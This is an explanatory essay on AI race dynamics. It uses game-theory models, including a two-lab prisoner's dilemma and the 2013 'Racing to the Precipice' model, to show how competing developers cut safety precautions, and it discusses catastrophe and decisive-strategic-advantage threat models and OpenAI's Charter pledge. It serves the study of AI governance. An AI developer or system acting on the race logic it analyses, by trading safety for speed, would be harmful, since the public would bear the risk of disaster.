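# Collective benefit and competition in AI development: can cooperation overcome the race?

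## What an AI race is and why it is a collective action problem

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable AI before the others do. A competitor that fears falling behind has a reason to move faster or take less care than it would alone. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics, and since 2013 they have had formal models of how it leads competitors to trade safety for speed.

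Few organisations can build the most capable AI systems, but nearly everyone stands to gain or lose from them. Developers' promises to build AI for everyone's benefit cover people outside the companies and countries that build it. Competition makes those promises harder to keep. A developer may prefer that the whole industry move more slowly and carefully, yet expect that if it slowed down alone, it would only lose its place to a rival.

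This kind of conflict is a collective action problem, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define as a situation in which all parties would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) distinguishes building common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from races, where they diverge. Cooperation is easier when companies want a common platform, because they mainly have to settle on one. In a race, each company still has a reason to break an agreement to slow down.

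Developers' own motives, their belief in a shared danger, and rules that bind all of them might still slow a race. A simple game between two labs shows how each would work and how much of it would be needed to slow them.

### Who races, and for what

The companies in the race are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete first of all for revenue. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, put OpenAI's sales for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic's at about $17 billion, though the two companies count revenue differently. A year earlier OpenAI was well ahead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then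 overtook OpenAI's.

A lead in this market also doesn't last long. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would be left selling only models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. It has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of sales.

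Being early brings other advantages. Askell and her co-authors point to switching costs, which keep customers from leaving, and to scarce inputs such as data, hardware and research talent, which the first company can secure before others do. But they question how large the advantage is. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and the market's response, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers do better. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. If following is that easy, being first is worth less. However, close followers also give a company more to lose by pausing, and Askell and her co-authors expect a race to be harder to calm when the competitors are close together.

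In a race between states, the prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They say this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone would confer a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative that America and its allies win. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race between states had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems,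 talent still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download.

The race between states and the race between companies differ in ways that affect how they could be slowed. The race between states would end if one gained a decisive strategic advantage, whereas companies may keep trying to stay ahead of each other indefinitely. Companies in one country also answer to a government that can fine them, while no comparable authority governs the United States and China. The race between states also affects the one between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, which also gives them an argument against domestic limits.

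### The costs that fall on others

A company that builds an unsafe product usually loses customers or faces lawsuits or fines. These penalties are much smaller when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, a cost economists call an externality. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to non-customers such as the pedestrians. Their AI examples include people accused of crimes, who can be hurt by a biased risk-assessment tool that a court system bought, and future generations, who cannot switch to a competitor. Companies also have little reason to consider the part of a catastrophe's damage that exceeds what they could pay, because they can lose no more than they own.

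Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders would collect the gains from a faster pace, while humanity at large would bear much of that risk.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers' expectations already make producers in older industries bear the cost of failure. In 2019 they saw little regulation aimed at AI.

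### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once between slowing down and racing. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing earns A one more point in either case, so A does not have to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 2 each, though each would have gotten 4 if both had slowed.

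This is a prisoner's dilemma because each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. The game's only equilibrium is for both to race. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If both labs are racing, one that stopped alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1. Both slowing is not an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by racing again.

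The numbers are illustrative. The dilemma depends only on their order, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same caveat about their own version for states, which uses 4, 3, 2 and 0. The thresholds worked out below do depend on the particular numbers. The game also leaves out the public, so the other lab's payoff has to stand in for everyone else's interest, though in practice the two can differ. A price war between labs, for example, is a collective action problem for them but good for their customers, so an agreement to stop it would benefit only the labs. AI has had such a price war. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September.

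The real payoffs may also have a different order. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both play safe get 1 point each per round, and two who both play unsafe get 2 each. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, because both players prefer the race to joint restraint. The experiment's game becomes a dilemma because unsafe play carries a risk of losing everything, which builds up over the rounds. Over a whole game, two always-safe players can expect 59 points each, while two always-unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair does better once the risk passes about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is not very dangerous may therefore see the race as healthy competition rather than a collective action problem.

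### Three ways out

Suppose each lab cares about the other's payoff as well as its own, and gives the other's a weight *w*. If B slows, A now values slowing at 4 + 4*w* and racing at 5 + *w*, so slowing is better when *w* is above 1/3. If B races, A values slowing at 1 + 5*w* and racing at 2 + 2*w*, which gives the same threshold. So two labs that each value the other's payoff more than a third as much as their own will both slow down, with no need to trust each other.

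Some developers have tried to write such a weight into their charters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. No one can infer a value of *w* from a charter, though. The company also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

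If only A has the motive, A slows and B races, so A gets 1 and B gets 5. At any weight above 1/3, A still prefers this outcome to both racing, and the payoffs add up to 6 instead of 4. But the selfish lab now leads, and whatever danger its racing creates remains. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights a similar warning in the prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's own approach cannot fully remove. A slows in this game because it counts B's success as a gain to others. If a lab believes its rival is careless, it may think the rival's success would harm the public, and then the same concern for the public becomes a reason to race.

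Belief in a shared danger works on purely selfish labs. Let any racing, by one lab or by both, carry a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If B slows, A can have a safe 4 or race for 5(1 − *p*). Above a probability of 0.2 the safe 4 is worth more. At 0.3, for instance, the expected payoffs are these:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0.7, 3.5 |
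| **A races** | 3.5, 0.7 | 1.4, 1.4 |

Now each lab prefers to slow if the other slows. If the other races, the danger is there anyway, and racing still has a higher payoff than slowing (1.4 against 0.7). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria: both labs slow, or both race. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. At a danger of 0.3, A should slow only if it thinks B is at least 58 per cent likely to slow. At a danger of 0.5, 25 per cent is enough. Trust made no difference in the original dilemma because racing was worth one extra point whatever B did.

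Both labs also have to share the belief. If A puts the danger at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.1, B races, and A's best response is to race too. A's greater fear therefore doesn't slow it down, although a strong enough motive would have.

In this simple game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any level of danger short of certainty, because one lab's restraint does not reduce the risk the other creates. The result changes if a second racer adds enough risk. If the danger is 0.3 with one lab racing and 0.7 with two, A expects a payoff of 0.7 from slowing and 0.6 from racing when its rival races, so it slows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a much fuller model of two profit-seeking firms and finds that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when risk is moderate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when risk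 is high.

In the summer of 2026, Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". More than a thousand of their employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement citing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. That pressure fits an assurance game equally well, since a lab that slows alone does worst in both games. The difference is that a lab that felt sure its rivals would slow would also slow in an assurance game, but would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow together. If he is right and the company means it, Anthropic is talking as a player in an assurance game would. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because a lab gives up nothing by asking everyone to slow.

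Motive and danger can together change the original game even when each is too weak to do so alone. Neither a weight of 0.2 nor a danger of 0.1 is enough by itself. With both, slowing is worth 4.8 to A when B slows, while racing is worth 4.68, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh likewise expect firms that count some of society's losses to slow down more easily.

A rule can make both labs slow even if neither is moved by goodwill or fear. With the original numbers, a penalty above 1 for racing is enough. Racing then brings a lab less than the 4 it would get by slowing when the other lab slows, and less than the 1 it would get by slowing when the other races, so both labs slow. The penalty has to exceed 1 on average. If an inspector catches only one racer in four, the fine must be above 4, so the means of checking matter as much as the size of the fine. The penalty also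 has to apply to both labs. If it applies only to A, then A slows and B races, which leaves A with 1 and B with 5, the same result as when only A has a motive to slow. Companies can move abroad, as Askell and colleagues note, and a national law does not apply to foreign rivals.

### What it would mean to override competition

Cooperation could override competition in two ways. It could replace rivalry as a motive, so that labs no longer care much about beating each other. The weight *w* represents this. Or labs could still want to win, but something could change the payoff from winning. A penalty does this directly. Belief in a shared danger does it too, because a lab that fears disaster still acts in its own interest but concludes that winning is worth less than it seemed.

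The second meaning, that incentives have changed, is easier to satisfy. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete in research, just as carmakers still compete although all of them must fit working brakes. Showing that incentives had changed would only require evidence that companies no longer gained from racing, whereas showing that motives had overridden the race would require examples of companies that gave up money or position when nothing forced them to and their rivals did not follow.

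## 2013: the first formal model of a race that trades safety for speed

In the two-lab game, each lab either slows or races, and the level of danger is fixed in advance. A real developer also decides how much care to take, which partly determines the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models this choice. Economists had been modelling patent races since the 1970s, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that research in those models creates no common danger. The person who announced the Oxford report on the forum LessWrong, in the post *A model of AI development*, knew of no similar analysis and asked readers for the closest work they knew. One reader offered a distant analogy, a model of bank runs.

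### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety slows it by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

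The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the loser's precautions. In the example, the less capable team wins and then has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI works, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which reuses the model, explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

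Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the widest possible gap in capability when µ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap when µ is 4.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first assume that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They support this by observing that organisations in 2013 knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was to build, so they could not tell how capable they were of building it.

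Teams with identical information have no reason to choose differently, so let all of them choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win brings *es*. The expected gain is ε*es*/µ.
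- In the races it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, *s* reaches its maximum of 1 and every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ also equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Half of all such races end in disaster, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each could have expected 0.5, but that choice would not have been stable. The model's payoffs imply that a team facing a perfectly safe rival does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82. It then wins two races in three instead of one in two, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54 while the rival's falls to 0.33, which gives the rival a reason to cut its safety too. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet,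 in which teams reduce their precautions a little at a time until no one gains by reducing them further.

Each team in this model knows exactly how its own precautions change the odds of disaster, and would lose everything if one happened. Fear of disaster is the only reason the teams take any precautions, but they take too few, because each compares the risk it adds with its own possible gain and ignores what its rival would lose. The chance of disaster can therefore still be 50 per cent even when every team correctly believes that the danger is shared.

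### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The trade-off is the same as before, except that a team's chance of winning without taking more risk now depends on its capability. A weak team would rarely win that way, so it has little to lose by taking risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, because scores rise with capability even though stronger teams choose higher safety levels.

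In the third version, every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins again, but its safety depends only on its lead over the second team (Δ) and the enmity (*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by choosing just below 0.4. The second team would do so, because overtaking would be worth nearly 0.4 to it and letting the leader win only 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, both options are worth 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to overtake. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*, or total safety once the lead is as large as the enmity.

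Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ is below *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if µ is below *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ is below *e*; otherwise add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

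The original report shows the results as curves. Worked out for µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for a real race. The model also defines a safety level of 1 as removing all risk, which is why the table can contain a zero. Comparisons between cells are more useful than the individual percentages.

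### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In every row of the table, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive and treat it as an information hazard, or harm caused by true knowledge.

Teams are safer when they don't know their own capability, because each then acts as an average competitor would, with a fair chance of winning and so something to lose by being reckless. A team that learns it is weak no longer has that reason for care. Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful, because they have to guard against losing to reckless rivals. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, a team that knows its capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. Even the strongest possible team therefore chooses only 0.5, the level every team chooses when none knows its capability, and all weaker teams choose less.

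Knowing every team's capability has a more mixed effect. A leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful, but two teams that can see they are level will drop nearly all their precautions. With the same numbers, this knowledge makes the leader safer only when its lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in one race out of four.

Armstrong and colleagues also say that, at an enmity of 1, races are safer when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. The table shows that the two risks are equal at µ = 1, and they differ only when µ is higher. With two teams and µ = 2, the risk is 33 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they also know each other's. At lower enmity, races can be safer when teams know everyone's capability, as in the second and fourth rows.

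One reader of the LessWrong announcement welcomed the result as something to cite when people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was too secretive. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he contributed to the report. But the report only partly supports secrecy. It recommends restricting knowledge when enmity or µ is high and sharing more when both are low, and a footnote adds that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

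The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model and use "decisiveness" to measure how reliably a small lead wins. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65 per cent of the time. Below that, races are safer when rivals can see each other's capabilities, because a rival that knows it is far behind stops taking risks. Knowing nobody's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

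Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits only in part, because the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Their example of a dangerous race with public knowledge is the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed that the two countries were close and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had been content to leave behind schedule.

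In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, by contrast, secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

### Enmity as a measure of shared goals

The model represents developers' motives with a parameter called enmity. The lower the enmity, the more of a rival's success a team counts as its own, and the less it gains by neglecting safety to win. Lower enmity reduces risk in every version of the model, except where the risk is already zero. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

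Bova and colleagues show that a binding promise by the winner to give away part of its profits has the same effect on safety as lower enmity, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner must give half its prize to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, this would lower the risk in the table from 67 to 42 per cent.

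The effect of reducing enmity depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. For two teams at µ = 1, the risk when capabilities are public is *e* − *e*²/3, which falls to zero as enmity does. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − 2/(3(1 + *e*)), which is still 39 per cent at an enmity of 0.1 and approaches one third as enmity falls to zero. This limit follows from the 2013 formula, but Armstrong and colleagues do not state it. Reducing enmity from 1 to almost zero would therefore only halve the original risk of 67 per cent.

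The reason is that the teams' scores are very close together. When enmity is 0.01, a team with a capability of 0.8 has an equilibrium safety level of about 0.792, which leaves it a score of 0.008. If it raised its safety by one percentage point, its score would drop below zero and any rival would beat it. The rivals this would let win are less capable teams, which have also chosen less safety. So the team holds back on precautions even though it hardly cares about winning, because it expects a worse outcome if the other side wins. A lab reasons the same way when it races because it believes its competitor is careless.

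At exactly zero enmity, teams can avoid this trap. If everyone else is perfectly safe, a team that doesn't care who wins gains nothing by cutting corners, so full safety by every team is also an equilibrium. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, where luck helps decide the winner, states that know only their own capability move to full safety as enmity approaches zero, because being a little more careful only slightly lowers a state's chance of winning instead of eliminating it. The one-third figure is therefore sensitive to the model's assumptions, but the result does show that teams with nearly identical goals can still race if each is unsure about the other.

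### Fewer teams, or a different technology

Risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk in the no-information case from 50 per cent to zero. Close to µ = 0, where ability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

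Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams.

The report's practical advice is to encourage groups to merge. When Armstrong presented the model on LessWrong again in 2017, under the title *AI arms race*, one commenter concluded that "we should hope for a monopoly on AI", one rich enough to absorb most researchers and buy up smaller groups. The model leaves out the public, as the two-lab game does, so it cannot show what might be wrong with a monopoly. A merger that reduces the risk of disaster could still harm the collective benefit in other ways.

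### One choice, one winner, one team's precautions

Each team in the model picks its safety level once and keeps it until the race is over. A commenter in the 2017 discussion objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically, and may rise a great deal if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. The commenter therefore doubted that a team's knowledge of its own capability raises the risk, but did not extend that doubt to knowledge of its rivals. The objection has force because a team that learned it was close to success could slow down, and the model does not allow for that. A reader in 2013 had already wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each decision would reveal something to the other teams. Later models, such as *To regulate or not* (2019), let the race run over many rounds.

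The model assumes a single winner, which rules out a close finish. Another commenter in 2017 imagined a thousand teams, several of which would succeed at about the same time and divide the world between different AIs. The commenter thought these AIs might go to war, or might strike bargains that left some people better off. Several participants also disputed the word "race". One argued that only the finish matters in a race to superintelligence, whereas the point of an arms race is to stay ahead. Another replied that large technology companies already profited from having the best AI of the moment. Commercial competition since then has supported that reply and weakened the model's assumption that there is only one prize, awarded at the end.

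The third assumption, that only the winner's precautions count, makes the model too optimistic. Real programmes run risky tests before anyone has won, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome too. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and therefore takes less care. For two teams with µ = 1 and both sides' safety counting equally, their formula gives a no-information risk of 75 per cent instead of 50 at an enmity of 1, and 25 per cent instead of zero at an enmity of 0.5. These figures leave out luck to match the 2013 model.

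Some early readers questioned whether the model was about AI. One suggested that bioengineering or a superweapon would fit it just as well. Armstrong replied that in AI the safe winner takes everything and a failure means everyone loses everything, whereas coming second in a nuclear arms race is "not so bad". He conceded that the model could fit many problems, but suspected that AI fit it best.

The strongest critic in 2013 thought the model assumed its conclusion. Skimping on safety saves money, this reader argued, but a reputation for accidents and privacy breaches loses it, and a model that includes only the savings will always produce a race to the bottom. Cars, for example, have airbags because manufacturers and their customers want them. Another participant in the discussion answered that organisations can also protect their reputations by hiding the damage, as the Soviet government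 tried to do after Chernobyl. A third worried more about whether developers would know which precautions they needed, since a company might sincerely believe that a separate safety team had the risk under control. The model assumes that a team always knows how safe it is. If a developer doesn't know, its customers can't judge its safety either, and its reputation will reflect the accidents that have already happened.

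## 2015 to 2020: promises of shared benefit and early proposals for cooperation

In the 2013 model, teams are more careful when it matters less to them which team wins. Between 2015 and 2020, AI developers and researchers made promises and proposals that could have had this effect in practice. The earliest relied on a developer having better motives than an ordinary company. By 2019, researchers were studying more closely what each company would gain or lose by cooperating.

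### OpenAI's founding promise and the argument about openness

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) aimed to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. Its donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It planned to encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It hoped to become a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest when human-level AI came within reach.

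In the two-lab game, this means one lab puts a large weight on everyone else's payoff, which does not slow a rival without the same motive. The plan also depended on research staying cheap enough for donors to fund. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money, and Microsoft's investment in it grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

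The founding statement also called for AI to be widely distributed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reproduced it with a safety condition: "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely" in that sentence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined whether wide distribution is safe in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected most openness to do good in the short term, but worried that sharing code and science, and possibly information about capabilities, would narrow the gap between competitors by the time advanced AI arrived. A developer that is barely ahead may lose its lead if it adopts any safety measure that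 takes time or limits performance. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was more likely to remain beneficial in the long term.

The 2013 model shows how large this effect could be. In the earlier example with public capabilities, a leader 0.2 ahead at an enmity of 0.5 could maintain a safety level of 0.4. If that leader publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to 0.05, its safety level falls in proportion, to 0.1.

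Sharing may also reduce enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues hoped, but in this example enmity would have to fall by three quarters, to 0.125, just to restore the original level of safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a better argument for one kind of openness. They found that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer when a small lead does not reliably win it.

Musk made a different case for openness when OpenAI was founded. He told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it. This argument addresses the fear that one group will use AI to dominate everyone else, but not Bostrom's worry about accidents, because a system that nobody can control is no safer when many people have it.

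OpenAI moved towards Bostrom's position. In its 2018 Charter, the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, later called OpenAI's hesitation over releasing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, a "misplaced worry". However, the worry was about how people might use the model, so the outcome of the release is weak evidence about whether openness speeds up a race.

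### The Asilomar principles and the danger of talking about a race

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California. It produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted on it. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Under other principles, AI should benefit as many people as possible, its economic gains should be shared broadly, and superintelligence should serve all of humanity "rather than one state or organization". The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook, whose employers were competing for the same researchers.

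The principles did not define corner-cutting or set up any way to check for it. A declaration like this could help in an assurance game, where each lab will slow down if it is confident the other will, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in an assurance game, a signature alone should not make the other lab much more confident, because a careless lab can sign as easily as a careful one.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were more concerned about language that undermines trust. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of someone winning it. Talk of a race can make rivals feel insecure and discourage them from discussing risks together, even if nobody is seriously racing yet. An actual race adds the temptation to cut corners and a greater risk of conflict, while a victory could concentrate power in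 very few hands. They encouraged researchers to describe AI as an opportunity for shared progress rather than as a race.

Their argument works well for an assurance game. Suppose a lab in the earlier game, where the danger of disaster is 30 per cent, thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to slow. That is above the 58 per cent it needs to justify slowing, so it slows too. After a year of speeches about winning the race, it lowers its estimate to 50 per cent and starts racing, although neither the technology nor the payoffs have changed. The missile race of the 1950s gives the argument some support, since the United States rushed to match a Soviet force that was mostly imaginary.

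If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, however, better language will not help. A lab that slows down because it is wrongly reassured that its rival is not racing gets the worst payoff in the game. Governments are also unlikely to make rules against a race that nobody will admit is happening. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated a real race as a danger in its own right and did not ask for silence about it, but following their advice requires a difficult judgment about when a warning does more good than harm.

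Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet the definition of an arms race. But he acknowledged that countries that believed there was one might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

### The Charter's pledge to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, goes beyond general principles and makes a specific commitment. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and warns that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even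 chance of success in the next two years".

The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was more likely than not to succeed within two years. The two organisations would then have to agree on terms. If OpenAI considered every rival careless, or always believed itself to be ahead, the pledge would never apply. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Keeping that commitment makes it less likely that a rival will succeed first.

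Judging a rival is also hard in practice. Asked at a conference late in 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He was not discussing the pledge, but a company that can't tell whether its closest competitor is safe can't tell whether the pledge applies to that competitor.

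Under the 2013 model, such a pledge could be valuable. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, everyone knows this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken. If the second team drops out, the leader is 0.4 ahead of its remaining rival and can raise its safety to 0.8, which cuts the risk of disaster from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The second team also benefits, because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

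But the leader has to be sure the second team will stay out. The leader cuts its score to 0.1 by raising its safety to 0.8, so the second team could return with a safety level just under 0.7, win the race and expect a payoff of nearly 0.7 instead of 0.4. A leader that foresees this will not slow down. The pledge therefore reduces risk only if something stops OpenAI from going back on it.

People inside OpenAI took the pledge seriously. Before Dario Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included preserving the clause, according to an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

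### Whether the pledge still stands

In December 2024, OpenAI put the pledge in doubt by proposing to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would not control. The proposal did not mention keeping the Charter, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the plan. The coalition had pointed out in an earlier letter that the for-profit's existing operating agreement placed the mission and the Charter's principles above profit.

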